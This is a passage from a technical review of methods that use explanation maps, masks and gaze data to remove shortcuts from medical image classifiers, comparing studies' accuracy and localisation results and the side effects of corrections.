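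The table shows the X-ray results, averaged over ten training runs, with standard deviations for the AUC. The IoU values use integrated gradients.

| Training method | Hospital task, AUC | Hospital task, IoU | View task, AUC | View task, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Masked training | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.02 |
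| Adversarial | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.05 |

On the hospital task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and IoU, though their gains in AUC were no larger than the ordinary network's variation between runs. Masked training had the highest AUC, but its effect on IoU depended on how the maps were made. IoU rose from 0.33 to 0.38 for maps made with integrated gradients, but fell from 0.41 to 0.38 for maps made by covering parts of the image and recording how the output changed.

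On the view task, ActDiff had the highest AUC but the lowest IoU, with almost no overlap between its maps and the masks. GradMask had the highest IoU on input-gradient maps, at 0.17, but its AUC was no better than guessing. Across all the X-ray runs, Viviano and colleagues did not find the positive correlation between AUC and IoU that they had seen on the synthetic images.

### When there was no shortcut to remove

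The researchers also built versions of the X-ray tasks in which the hospital or view was unrelated to the disease. These versions have no bias to correct, so a correction can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged.

| Training method | Hospital task, AUC | View task, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Masked training | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.92 | 0.65 |
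| GradMask | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.93 | 0.75 |

GradMask and RRR did no real harm, but ActDiff did a lot, and its AUC on the hospital task varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20. When much smaller penalty weights were allowed, ActDiff's AUC on that task returned to 0.93, but the weight was 10⁻¹⁶, which effectively switches the penalty off. On the view task its AUC still reached only 0.61. A developer who applied such a method without first confirming that the classifier was biased could make a sound classifier much worse.

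### Why only the synthetic images behaved as expected

In the synthetic images, the box and the crosses are separate objects, and nothing else predicts the answer. A network that stops using the box has to count crosses, so a map that moves from the corner to the crosses shows that the network has made this switch.

In an X-ray, the hospital or the view affects the whole image, including the part inside the mask, so a network can use the lung area and still rely on the shortcut, which results in a high IoU and a poor AUC.

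A network can also classify accurately even though its maps look wrong. Viviano and colleagues point out that a network may learn to detect a pattern inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns elsewhere. Masked training removes the real background, so the network doesn't learn to ignore shoulders or ribs. Its maps can highlight those areas even if its diagnoses depend mainly on the heart. On the synthetic task too, the masked networks classified correctly although their maps still highlighted the box.

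### How strong the evidence is

The crude circular masks in the hospital task excluded the edges of the picture but did not mark the heart, so a high IoU there means only that the network made little use of the edges. The mismatch between IoU and AUC was greater in the view task, even though its boxes were more precise, so crude masks cannot fully explain it.

The study hardly tested RRR. The researchers tried penalty weights between 0.0001 and 10, and chose 0.0001 for both shifted X-ray tasks. Ross and colleagues had used 1,000 in most of their experiments. The two values are not directly comparable, because the size of the gradients depends on the network and the images, but choosing the lowest weight in the range more or less turned the penalty off. On the view task, the RRR network performed like an ordinary one, with an AUC of 0.21 compared with the ordinary network's 0.20. Its poor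 result on the hospital task was probably due to chance or to a different learning rate, which sets how far the network's weights move at each training step.

ActDiff's success on the view task is also doubtful evidence that its penalty helps. In the search with smaller penalty weights, ActDiff scored 0.71 on this task with a weight of about 10⁻¹², slightly better than before. A weight that small should barely change the training, although Viviano and colleagues suspect that even tiny weights have a strong effect when the masks are small. ActDiff's learning rate was almost 600 times lower than the ordinary network's, and this may have mattered more.

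A bigger problem is that the validation images had the reversed correlation, like the test images. The researchers used the validation images to choose the settings and the point in training at which to keep each network. A hospital that does not know its classifier has a shortcut would have no validation images with the reversed correlation. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues repeated the experiment with validation images that had the same correlation as the training images. They set every penalty weight to 1, kept the other settings and ran each method five times. The table compares the test AUCs.

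| Training method | Hospital task, reversed validation data | Hospital task, ordinary validation data | View task, reversed validation data | View task, ordinary validation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
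| RRR | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

On the view task, ActDiff fell from 0.68 to 0.33, below the ordinary network. Its penalty weight had changed only from 1.6 to 1, so most of the original gain must have come from using reversed data to choose the network. Masked training and GradMask kept their gains on the hospital task. Developers would have had no warning of the failures, because the ordinary networks' validation AUCs were 0.96 and 0.92.

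The study is still good evidence that IoU is a poor measure of whether a correction worked, but it is weaker evidence that correcting explanations cannot help, because it did not properly test RRR and GradMask helped on one task.

### Learning from two example explanations

In *Learning from Exemplary Explanations*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023) found that explanation quality and accuracy moved in opposite directions. Their method needs only one good and one bad explanation, so that radiologists don't have to draw thousands of masks.

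They first trained a network on 3,200 chest X-rays to distinguish COVID-19, other lung opacity, viral pneumonia and healthy lungs. They then made a Grad-CAM heatmap for each image and multiplied it by the image, which leaves only the highlighted parts visible. A program picked the best and worst examples by comparing the heatmaps with existing masks. For every training image, the added loss was:

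max(distance to the good example − distance to the bad example + 1, 0)

This is zero once an image's highlighted parts are closer to the good example than to the bad one by at least 1.

After retraining, the heatmaps highlighted 70.5% of the relevant region, up from 68.5%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. It fell most for COVID-19, from 92.5% to 85.5%, and rose for healthy lungs, from 93% to 95.5%.

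Hagos and colleagues suggest that the original network may have been using marks, text and timestamps in the images. If so, some loss of accuracy would suggest that the correction worked. They also suggest that two examples may have been too few or badly chosen. The study used the same good example for all four diagnoses, although the signs of disease differ. Only a test on images without the marks could decide between these explanations, and the study did not include one. The improvement in the heatmaps is also uncertain, because a heatmap can cover more of the relevant region by covering more of the whole image.

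Research on text gives another reason why explanations may not help. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) gave language models written explanations of similar examples as extra input. This raised accuracy from below 65% to above 95% on a synthetic task, but brought no improvement on three existing datasets with human explanations. They argue that an explanation helps only under certain conditions, and that a model may already have, or be able to infer, the information a person would provide. Similarly, a mask of the lungs adds little if a network already relies on the lungs.

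### Mask-supervised networks in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies report that masks improve both attention and accuracy, but many test only on images from the training source. Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, trained a vision transformer on 3,025 X-rays with expert outlines of four conditions. This type of model divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to give each one. One loss term penalised differences between the attention maps and the outlines. Another, which needed no outlines, penalised similarity between the maps for different diseases.

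The experts' outlines of the disease contributed little to the AUC, which was 88.1% without either term, 88.4% with the outlines alone, and 89.3% with the term that needs no outlines. Adding the outlines to that term left the AUC at 89.3%, though it improved two other measures of accuracy by about two points, roughly the variation between runs. Shu and colleagues also tested on images with added noise, but not on images from another hospital.

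Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, trained a transformer to diagnose and outline lesions at the same time. To judge its attention, they found the patch whose activations were most similar to the network's summary of the whole image, and checked whether that patch lay within the lesion's bounding box. The table gives accuracy, then the share of images in which the patch lay within the box, both in per cent. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, without masks.

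| Images | Transformer | Transformer with masks | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 88.8 / 7.1 | 89.7 / 12.8 | 86.2 / 69.0 |
| Skin lesions | 83.0 / 39.3 | 86.2 / 26.8 | 86.7 / 95.4 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 84.7 / 4.0 | 85.6 / 12.1 | 88.4 / 41.0 |

Training with masks raised accuracy on all three datasets but made localisation worse on the skin images. A transformer pretrained on medical images and text found the lesion in 38.5% of the breast images, five times as often as the ordinary transformer, but both were 88.8% accurate. The localisation measure compares activations, not how much each patch influenced the diagnosis, which may explain part of the mismatch. Bai and colleagues give two baseline accuracies for pneumothorax, 84.7% and 78.9%, so the size of the gain on that dataset is unclear. All the test images came from the same datasets as the training images.

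In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026), Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues found that heatmaps and accuracy improved together. They trained a second network to distinguish the classifier's heatmaps from real lung masks, and trained the classifier to produce heatmaps that the second network could not tell from real masks. For DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, the share of the heatmap outside the lungs fell from 32.5% to 27.0%. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, rose from 0.898 to 0.926.

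These images come from the collection that Hagos and colleagues used, so the same kind of supervision has coincided with both a loss and a gain in accuracy on images from the same source. The gain is hard to interpret because Batchuluun and colleagues enlarged the smaller classes with rotated, flipped, blurred or brightened copies before dividing the data, so versions of one X-ray could end up in both the training and test sets. Of the 5,000 images of viral pneumonia, 3,655 were such copies. Batchuluun and colleagues also noticed that in some misclassified cases the heatmap had become too narrow and missed other important parts of the lung.

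*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, dropped the second network. The new method penalised heatmaps that were stronger outside the lungs than inside, and discouraged the classifier from depending much more on any one of texture, shape and brightness than on the other two. DenseNet-121's F1 score rose from 0.899 to 0.931. However, the team used the same collection and again made the copies before dividing it, so this result has the same weakness.

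### Tests at other hospitals

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, asked whether a heatmap that concentrates on the chest is a sign that a neural network was right to report a disease. They trained DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They did not correct the networks.

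The main measure is the chance that a correct positive finding scores higher than a false one, so 0.5 means the score is uninformative. The table shows the results for DenseNet-121. Confidence here means the distance between the network's output and its threshold for reporting a disease.

| Test images | Heatmap concentration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
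| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The heatmaps were informative only in Hanoi, and for the transformer they scored close to 0.5 everywhere. Chapagai and colleagues then used NIH images to fit a rule that combined heatmaps with confidence. At equal confidence, NIH findings with concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the rule treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi the opposite was true, and adding the heatmaps made the rule worse at detecting errors.

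A false positive can have a convincing heatmap because the network reports a disease when the image contains strong apparent evidence of it, and that evidence usually lies in the chest whether or not the patient is ill. The reversal in Hanoi probably reflects a different mix of diseases and errors, since the link was weak within most individual diseases. The measure also counted the whole chest as relevant, so a network could score well even if it focused on the wrong lung.

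In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained networks with expert guidance and tested them on data from elsewhere. Five radiologists and three residents read the same 80 X-rays up to nine times while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers darkened the parts of each X-ray that the reader had not looked at and retrained seven kinds of network on the darkened images. They then froze most of each network and trained its final layers on ordinary X-rays. The method resembles the masked training in the study by Viviano and colleagues, but it uses gaze instead of drawn masks.

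Using gaze data from all eight readers raised the AUC by 5.9 percentage points on X-rays from Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The researchers then tested the networks, without retraining, on two outside collections, where the task was to separate normal from abnormal images rather than to grade severity. The table shows the average AUC in per cent.

| Gaze used in training | SIIM-FISABIO-RSNA | MIMIC-Eye |
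|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 67.4 |
| One reader (average of eight) | 68.8 | 66.0 |
| Three residents | 70.7 | 67.0 |
| Five radiologists | 70.8 | 66.5 |
| Four radiologists and one resident | 71.2 | 66.9 |
| All eight readers | 73.0 | 68.2 |

Guidance from every group of readers improved the result on the first collection, but none changed it significantly on the second. Guidance from one reader made the average result on MIMIC-Eye worse. The radiologist whose gaze helped most in Atlanta ranked last of the eight on both outside collections, so results at the training hospital did not predict whose gaze would help elsewhere. Convolutional networks gained most in Atlanta, while one of the two transformers got worse and the other did not improve.

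These gains may not come from the gaze. Kittisut and colleagues trained only the final layers of the networks without gaze, but retrained every layer of the others, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Retraining the whole network on the same 80 X-rays without darkening them would have been a fairer comparison. They also did not check whether the retrained networks' attribution maps moved towards the places where the readers had looked, so even the gain on the first collection does not show that better explanations go with better accuracy.

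### When corrections have carried over to new data

Corrections have worked most reliably when the shortcut is in a different part of the image from the evidence of disease, as with the box beside the crosses, the grey squares beside the digits, and the gel around the sugar beet leaves. Corrections have been less reliable when the shortcut overlaps the evidence, as brightness did in the hand X-rays.

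The image must also contain enough other information for a correct diagnosis, as the hyperspectral images of the leaves did. The network must actually use the shortcut, and the shortcut must fail in the new data. In the study by Viviano and colleagues, no method gained more than 0.01 in AUC when there was no correlation between hospital or view and disease.

Marks that leave out part of the evidence can cancel the benefit. In the gaze study, one reader's attention preserved about 21% of each image, compared with 45% across the images from all eight readers. Only training with the full group's gaze data beat the baseline on both outside datasets.

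Finally, developers need some images in which the shortcut does not hold, to choose how strongly to correct the model and when to stop training. Viviano and colleagues recommend collecting validation images from a different environment, where background conditions are likely to differ, and note that developers can do this without knowing what the shortcut is.

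## Does removing one bias create other errors?

A network that can no longer use a ruler for its diagnosis should ideally use the lesion instead. But the correction may also have weakened its response to the lesion or made it more likely to rely on a different shortcut. Correcting a network that has no bias can also do harm, as the ActDiff penalty did in the study by Viviano and colleagues.

### Planted artefacts in skin, bowel and chest images

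In their 2025 study, Pahde and colleagues also corrected networks for three of the artefacts they had planted: the black circle in melanoma images, the timestamp in endoscopy images with disease, and the extra brightness in X-rays with enlarged hearts. The table shows ResNet50's clean accuracy, then its biased accuracy, in per cent. They did not use RRR against brightness, which has no outline to mask.

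| Method | Skin, black circle | Bowel, timestamp | Chest, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87 / 28 | 97 / 62 | 81 / 44 |
| RRR | 84 / 51 | 97 / 82 | – |
| RR-ClArC | 86 / 76 | 97 / 96 | 82 / 79 |
| P-ClArC | 82 / 59 | 83 / 92 | 72 / 76 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 87 / 60 | 97 / 92 | 81 / 76 |

RR-ClArC, which penalises the model's sensitivity to the artefact's concept direction, recovered most of the accuracy lost to the artefact and changed accuracy on clean data by at most one point. RRR recovered less. P-ClArC, which projects the direction out without retraining, raised accuracy on biased data but lowered it on clean data by 5, 14 and 9 points.

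P-ClArC raised accuracy by 30 points on bowel images with a timestamp and lowered it by 14 points on those without one. It would raise overall accuracy at a hospital only if more than about 32% of the hospital's images had a timestamp.

The ranking of the methods depends on the network. In VGG16, P-ClArC cut clean accuracy on the skin images from 85% to 42%, and RRR had higher biased accuracy than RR-ClArC (73% against 64%). In the vision transformer, RR-ClArC hardly worked. Biased accuracy rose from 27% to 31% on skin images and from 25% to 31% on chest images, and stayed at 42% on bowel images. In all three cases, the penalty had reduced the transformer's measured sensitivity along the concept direction to 0.00, as intended, but the artefact still changed the diagnoses.

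Average accuracy can hide this kind of error. Pahde and colleagues also planted noise in the ECGs of patients with thickened heart muscle. Adding the noise to every test recording lowered the uncorrected network's accuracy only from 96% to 94%, because that figure is averaged over 23 conditions. But the false positive rate for thickened heart muscle rose from 0% to 43%. RR-ClArC reduced it to 9% and P-ClArC to 2%. Neither method lowered accuracy on clean recordings, so projection, which P-ClArC uses, does not always cause damage.

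The penalty's weight also affects the result. The weights that Pahde and colleagues selected for RR-ClArC ranged from 10 to 5 trillion, so a developer cannot assume that a weight chosen for one network will work for another.

### How projection weakens a valid feature

Removing a shortcut by projection can also weaken a valid feature, by an amount that depends on the angle between their directions in the network. Suppose both directions have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.6, as with (1, 0) for the shortcut and (0.6, 0.8) for the valid feature. Projection deletes everything along the shortcut's direction, which turns the valid feature's vector into (0, 0.8) and reduces its length to 0.8.

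Suppose the later layers have learned to measure the valid feature along u, by multiplying the activations by u. Before projection, a lesion that shows the feature at strength 1 gives 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. After projection it gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the later layers receive 64% of the signal. In general, the share that remains is 1 − cosine²:

| Cosine similarity | Signal remaining |
|---|---|
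| 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 91% |
| 0.6 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 19% |

Retraining the later layers can recover the lost signal. If they used the direction (0, 1.25) instead, the result would be 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, still unaffected by the shortcut. RR-ClArC lets the layers learn this, but P-ClArC does not. Pahde and colleagues attribute P-ClArC's low biased accuracy on skin images in VGG16 to the same limitation. To recover the signal when the two directions are close, the later layers must amplify what little remains, along with any noise in it. At a cosine of 0.9, they would have to multiply the remaining signal by about 2.3.

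Pahde and colleagues warn that a melanoma network may represent the colour patterns of lesions together with natural differences in skin tone. Suppose the directions representing the two have a cosine of 0.6, and a developer projects out skin tone so that the network cannot use it. This reduces a melanoma's colour signal from 1 to 0.64. If the threshold for reporting a melanoma is 0.7, the network will miss this one.

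Reactive P-ClArC restored accuracy on clean images because it doesn't alter most of them, so they keep their full signal. An image that triggers the correction still loses 36% of the signal in the example. Checking for the shortcut before correcting doesn't prevent this loss if the shortcut is skin tone, because every patient has a skin tone.

### Real artefacts in skin photographs

All the corrections in the 2025 comparison targeted planted artefacts. Bareeva and colleagues corrected networks that diagnose skin photographs for three real artefacts: band-aids, skin markings and light reflections. The table shows percentage accuracy on photographs without these artefacts, then on photographs with them. The reactive version here applies a correction only when an artefact is detected and the diagnosis is one associated with it.

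| Network | No correction | P-ClArC | Reactive P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3 / 80.4 | 61.0 / 80.4 | 83.0 / 80.4 |
| VGG16 | 79.5 / 78.6 | 63.8 / 76.8 | 79.2 / 83.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 83.9 | 51.5 / 60.7 | 84.4 / 58.9 |

P-ClArC lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 16 to 34 points. Accuracy understates the damage to EfficientNet-B0, which was still right 51.5% of the time but whose F1 score fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. The corrected network had probably stopped distinguishing between lesions. A network that gave every lesion the same diagnosis, and was right 51.5% of the time, would have an F1 score of 68% for that diagnosis and zero for the other seven, which also averages 8.5%.

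The reactive version repaired nearly all of this damage, but it did not help EfficientNet-B0 on photographs with an artefact, where accuracy was 25 points lower than without correction. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from the shortcut, because the artefacts in these test images still correlate with particular diagnoses. The sample also appears to contain only 56 photographs with artefacts, because all the accuracies on them are multiples of 1/56.

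Damage can build up when developers remove several artefacts. If three perpendicular shortcut directions each have a cosine of 0.5 with a valid feature, projecting out all three leaves 25% of the feature's signal. When Bareeva and colleagues suppressed ten planted artefacts in synthetic pictures of birds, VGG16's accuracy on clean images fell from 91.8% to 4.6%. The reactive version restored it to 91.8%.

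### When other shortcuts remain

Medical images often contain several shortcuts, and removing one can make another more harmful. Li and colleagues named this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues documented it in several image collections, including pictures of cars in which both the background and an accompanying object predict the label. When Alavi applied a reweighting method called Just Train Twice to the car pictures, it closed the accuracy gap due to the background but widened the one due to the object to 16.4 points.

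Alavi explains the effect with a linear model in which each feature adds evidence for or against the correct label. A feature that points to the correct label in a share p of the training images adds evidence of size log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose an X-ray classifier is trained on images in which the lungs point to the correct diagnosis 80% of the time, a tag 75% and a colour cast 85%. The sizes of their evidence are then 1.39, 1.10 and 1.73. The classifier is right when the total is positive. The table gives the totals for patients whose lungs point to the correct diagnosis.

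| Patients | No correction | Tag removed | Colour cast removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut misleads | 4.22 | 3.12 | 2.48 |
| Only the tag misleads | 2.02 | 3.12 | 0.29 |
| Only the colour cast misleads | 0.75 | −0.35 | 2.48 |
| Both mislead | −1.45 | −0.35 | 0.29 |

Removing the tag makes the classifier wrong about patients whose images have a misleading colour cast. The classifier gives the colour cast the same weight as before, but without the tag, the evidence from the lungs no longer outweighs it. No group goes from wrong to correct. Worst-group accuracy is 0% before and after, so a developer who checks only that number would miss the new errors.

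If developers remove the colour cast instead, the classifier gets every group right, because the evidence from the lungs outweighs the tag. Alavi proves that in this model, worst-group accuracy never falls as developers remove more shortcuts. They can stop once the valid evidence outweighs all the remaining shortcuts combined, and removing the strongest shortcuts first takes the fewest removals.

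Deep networks behaved similarly. Alavi pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark to some pictures, so that both background and watermark predicted the type of bird. The table shows percentage accuracy after training the network to ignore either the background or the watermark.

| Pictures | No correction | Background ignored | Watermark ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the watermark misleads | 97.3 | 93.5 | – |
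| Only the background misleads | 91.9 | – | 86.2 |
| Worst group | 66.5 | 93.4 | 85.8 |

Ignoring both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. The new errors were small here because the bird was easy to recognise. They were much larger when Alavi added eight shortcuts to small pictures of cats and dogs, where the animal was harder to recognise than any shortcut. Removing four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four could mislead the classifier.

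The eight shortcuts were also hard to find. Changing one of them rarely changed the network's answer, because the others outweighed it. In three of five runs, a test that counted changed answers found none of them, but a test that measured changes in the network's score found all eight. A hospital that removes a tag from an X-ray and gets the same diagnosis therefore cannot conclude that the network does not use the tag.

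Alavi corrected the networks by training them on edited images, without using explanations. But the mechanism depends on which shortcuts remain, so it should also apply when an explanation penalty removes one of several shortcuts. Friedrich and colleagues may have seen an example when their corrected skin network highlighted the dark corners of a photograph. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of correction methods, warns that the usual tests would miss a switch to another shortcut, because they check only whether a model avoids known ones.

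### How removing a feature can hurt some groups

Removing a shortcut can reduce accuracy even when the shortcut contains no information beyond what the valid features provide. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that this can happen even with a linear model and data without noise.

Their argument concerns models with more features than training examples. In such models, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and training tends to pick the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Removing a feature changes which set that is.

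In one of their examples, the correct answer is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, where the z's are valid features. A spurious feature, s, equals z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = z₃ = 0, s = 1 and the answer 2.

Without s, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and the other features a weight of zero, because nothing in the training data shows that they matter. The squared weights sum to 4. With s, the model can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which also fits the example and reduces the sum to 2. Because s depends on all three valid features, the second model in effect computes 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. Its weight for z₂ is right by luck, and its weight for z₃ is badly wrong.

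| New case | Correct answer | Model with s | Model without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 1, z₃ = 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, z₃ = 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Removing s therefore harms a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps one whose members differ mainly in z₃. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two groups, but the paper's own numbers give this result.) Balancing the data does not solve the problem, since Khani and Liang prove that removing s can increase the error even when s and the answer are unrelated in both the training and test data. A developer has to test each group to find out whether removal helps or harms it.

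The same reasoning shows how a model can come to rely more on a second shortcut. Suppose z₁ and two spurious features all equal 1 in the training example, and the answer is again 2. The sum of squared weights is smallest when each feature has a weight of 2/3. When the developer removes one spurious feature, the weight of the other rises to 1. In Alavi's table, the remaining shortcut's weight stayed the same, but a feature that had offset it was removed.

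Khani and Liang then trained small neural networks on 1,000 photographs of celebrities to predict whether a person is wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was an extra input indicating whether the person is wearing earrings. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of photographs | With the earrings input | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
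| Only earrings | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Only lipstick | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by almost 26 points, but about two thirds of the photographs belong to groups that lost accuracy. Accuracy fell by 11 points for people with both lipstick and earrings. This group corresponds to patients with both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, who are easy for a network to diagnose as long as it can use the drain. The experiment is milder than a real correction because the earrings were still visible in the photographs.

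More data reduces the losses. In a similar test with pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the two models shrank as the training set grew. Unlabelled images can help too. Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a model without that input on these photographs and the original 1,000. Overall accuracy recovered from 82.5% to 83.2%, and accuracy for people with only earrings stayed high, at 58.7%. But accuracy for people with both was still only 85.2%.

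### Shortcuts that carry clinical information

A pacemaker is not a sign that a heart is enlarged, but people with pacemakers have heart disease more often than other people.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have an enlarged heart, and that 15% of these patients and 3% of the others have a pacemaker. Of the 54 patients with a pacemaker, 30 (56%) have an enlarged heart, compared with 170 (18%) of the 946 without one. If the outline of the heart is hard to see, a network that ignores the pacemaker will underestimate the risk for patients who have one. But if the network relies on the pacemaker, it will tend to miss enlarged hearts in the much larger group without one.

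Which error matters more depends on what the hospital uses the network for. If the network is meant to report heart size, it should measure the heart, because the doctor can already see the pacemaker. If it is meant to predict which patients will become seriously ill, the pacemaker may be valid evidence, as asthma was in Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data.

Alavi measured how much accuracy a network loses by ignoring informative shortcuts, using the cat and dog pictures with four planted shortcuts. The uncorrected network classified about 99.2% of ordinary test pictures correctly, while the animal alone allowed an accuracy of only about 73%. Accuracy fell on some pictures even though none of the remaining shortcuts pointed to the wrong answer. The network had misread the animal in these pictures and had been right only because of a shortcut. A correction would reduce a hospital classifier's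 accuracy in the same way wherever the signs of disease are faint and the shortcut still predicts the disease. Pahde and colleagues searched for pacemakers but did not correct a network for them, so their study does not measure this loss.

### Errors among men and women

*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) examined how explanation-based corrections affect the balance of errors between groups. The study is not medical. The researchers trained a network to classify people in 1,830 everyday photographs as male or female, then corrected it with CAIPI, RRR or both. Instead of human feedback, they used existing outlines of the people and treated everything outside the outlines as irrelevant.

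The uncorrected network was right 74.6% of the time, and women accounted for 53.8% of its errors. Satriani and colleagues tried 22 versions of the corrections. Errors became more evenly divided between women and men in 16 versions and less evenly in five, but accuracy rose in only two, by less than one percentage point. In the worst case, accuracy fell to 62.9%.

A classifier can divide its errors more evenly between women and men while misclassifying more of both. The researchers highlight a version of CAIPI that lowered women's share of the errors to 52.0%, but its accuracy was only 66.1%. Across the 257 test images, the number of misclassified women rose from about 35 to 45, and the number of misclassified men from about 30 to 42. (These counts are approximate because the published accuracies do not match whole numbers of images.) Women's share fell because errors among men rose slightly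 more. This version also had the heatmaps that overlapped most with the people in the photographs.

The best version of CAIPI raised accuracy to 75.4% and lowered women's share of the errors to 52.8%. That is one or two fewer errors for women and almost no change for men. With about 65 errors in total, even the original imbalance could be due to chance. The outlines also included clothing, so the network could still use stereotypes about how men and women dress.

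Pahde and colleagues and Bareeva and colleagues report accuracy only for all patients together, so it is unclear from their results whether a correction helps one sex, age group or skin tone at the expense of another. There are reasons to expect uneven effects. The reflection direction that Bareeva and colleagues removed also responds to pale skin, so removing it could affect patients differently depending on their skin tone. In one of the datasets that Olesen and colleagues studied, chest drains were more common among men than women, so a correction for drains would change a larger share of men's diagnoses than women's. It could reduce false alarms for collapsed lung among men, but it could also make the network miss more of the men who have one.

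## Can clinicians give feedback that is good enough?

Most of the corrections described so far used feedback that did not come from clinicians. Ross and colleagues, Teso and Kersting, and Friedrich and colleagues planted decoys whose positions they knew. Rieger and colleagues found the skin patches with a program, Satriani and colleagues used existing outlines, and Bender and colleagues mostly used a second network as the teacher. The plant biologist who advised Schramowski and colleagues gave only one rule for all the leaves.

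These experiments show how well a method works with nearly perfect feedback. In practice, a radiologist would have to notice the shortcut, mark it accurately and keep doing so over many images. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), a study of how people respond to a model's explanations, found that they criticise the few features that most obviously contradict their expectations and pass over the rest. Their feedback was imprecise and varied widely in kind and amount from person to person. The paper warns against feeding such comments into a model unchanged.

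### Physicians retraining a classifier

*MEDebiaser* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that lets physicians retrain a classifier without an engineer. The program shows a Grad-CAM heatmap for each condition in an image. If the heatmap looks wrong, the physician draws a polygon around the region that the network should use. The program then retrains the network with an added loss term, the mean squared difference between heatmap and polygon, and shows new heatmaps for the next round. To save time, the program can rank the images by the network's confidence, by how concentrated the heatmap is, or by how often the condition occurs together with others.

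The researchers first tested the method on about a tenth of the NIH chest X-rays. Physicians marked 100 images, chosen mainly for pleural thickening, a rare label that the network often got wrong. In the table, precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of cases found.

| Training | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.613 | 0.129 | 0.306 |
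| 100 chosen images, marks not used | 0.613 | 0.140 | 0.320 |
| 100 chosen images, marks used | 0.675 | 0.160 | 0.375 |
| 50 chosen images, marks used | 0.620 | 0.138 | 0.312 |
| 100 random images, marks used | 0.631 | 0.141 | 0.323 |

The second and third rows use the same images and differ only in the marks, so comparing them is a fair test of what the marks add. However, the comparison gives only one figure per setting and doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. The physicians also picked the 100 images from the validation and test sets, so the researchers may have tested the network partly on images they had used to retrain it. Even after correction, about five in six of the network's positive predictions were wrong.

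Six ear, nose and throat physicians then used the program, each paired with an engineer, on a network trained with 3,084 endoscope images of the ear. They worked on one rare label, whose published examples show a foreign object and a strand of hair. Each physician drew 18 to 49 marks over three to five rounds, which took 6 to 19 minutes, not counting retraining. One drew rough outlines with few points and another traced the edges carefully, but all six averaged 21 to 23 seconds per mark. At that rate, marking 3,000 images once each would take about 18 hours. One physician did not want to spend much time on such work even with the reduced number of images, and another said it would become exhausting with a lot of data.

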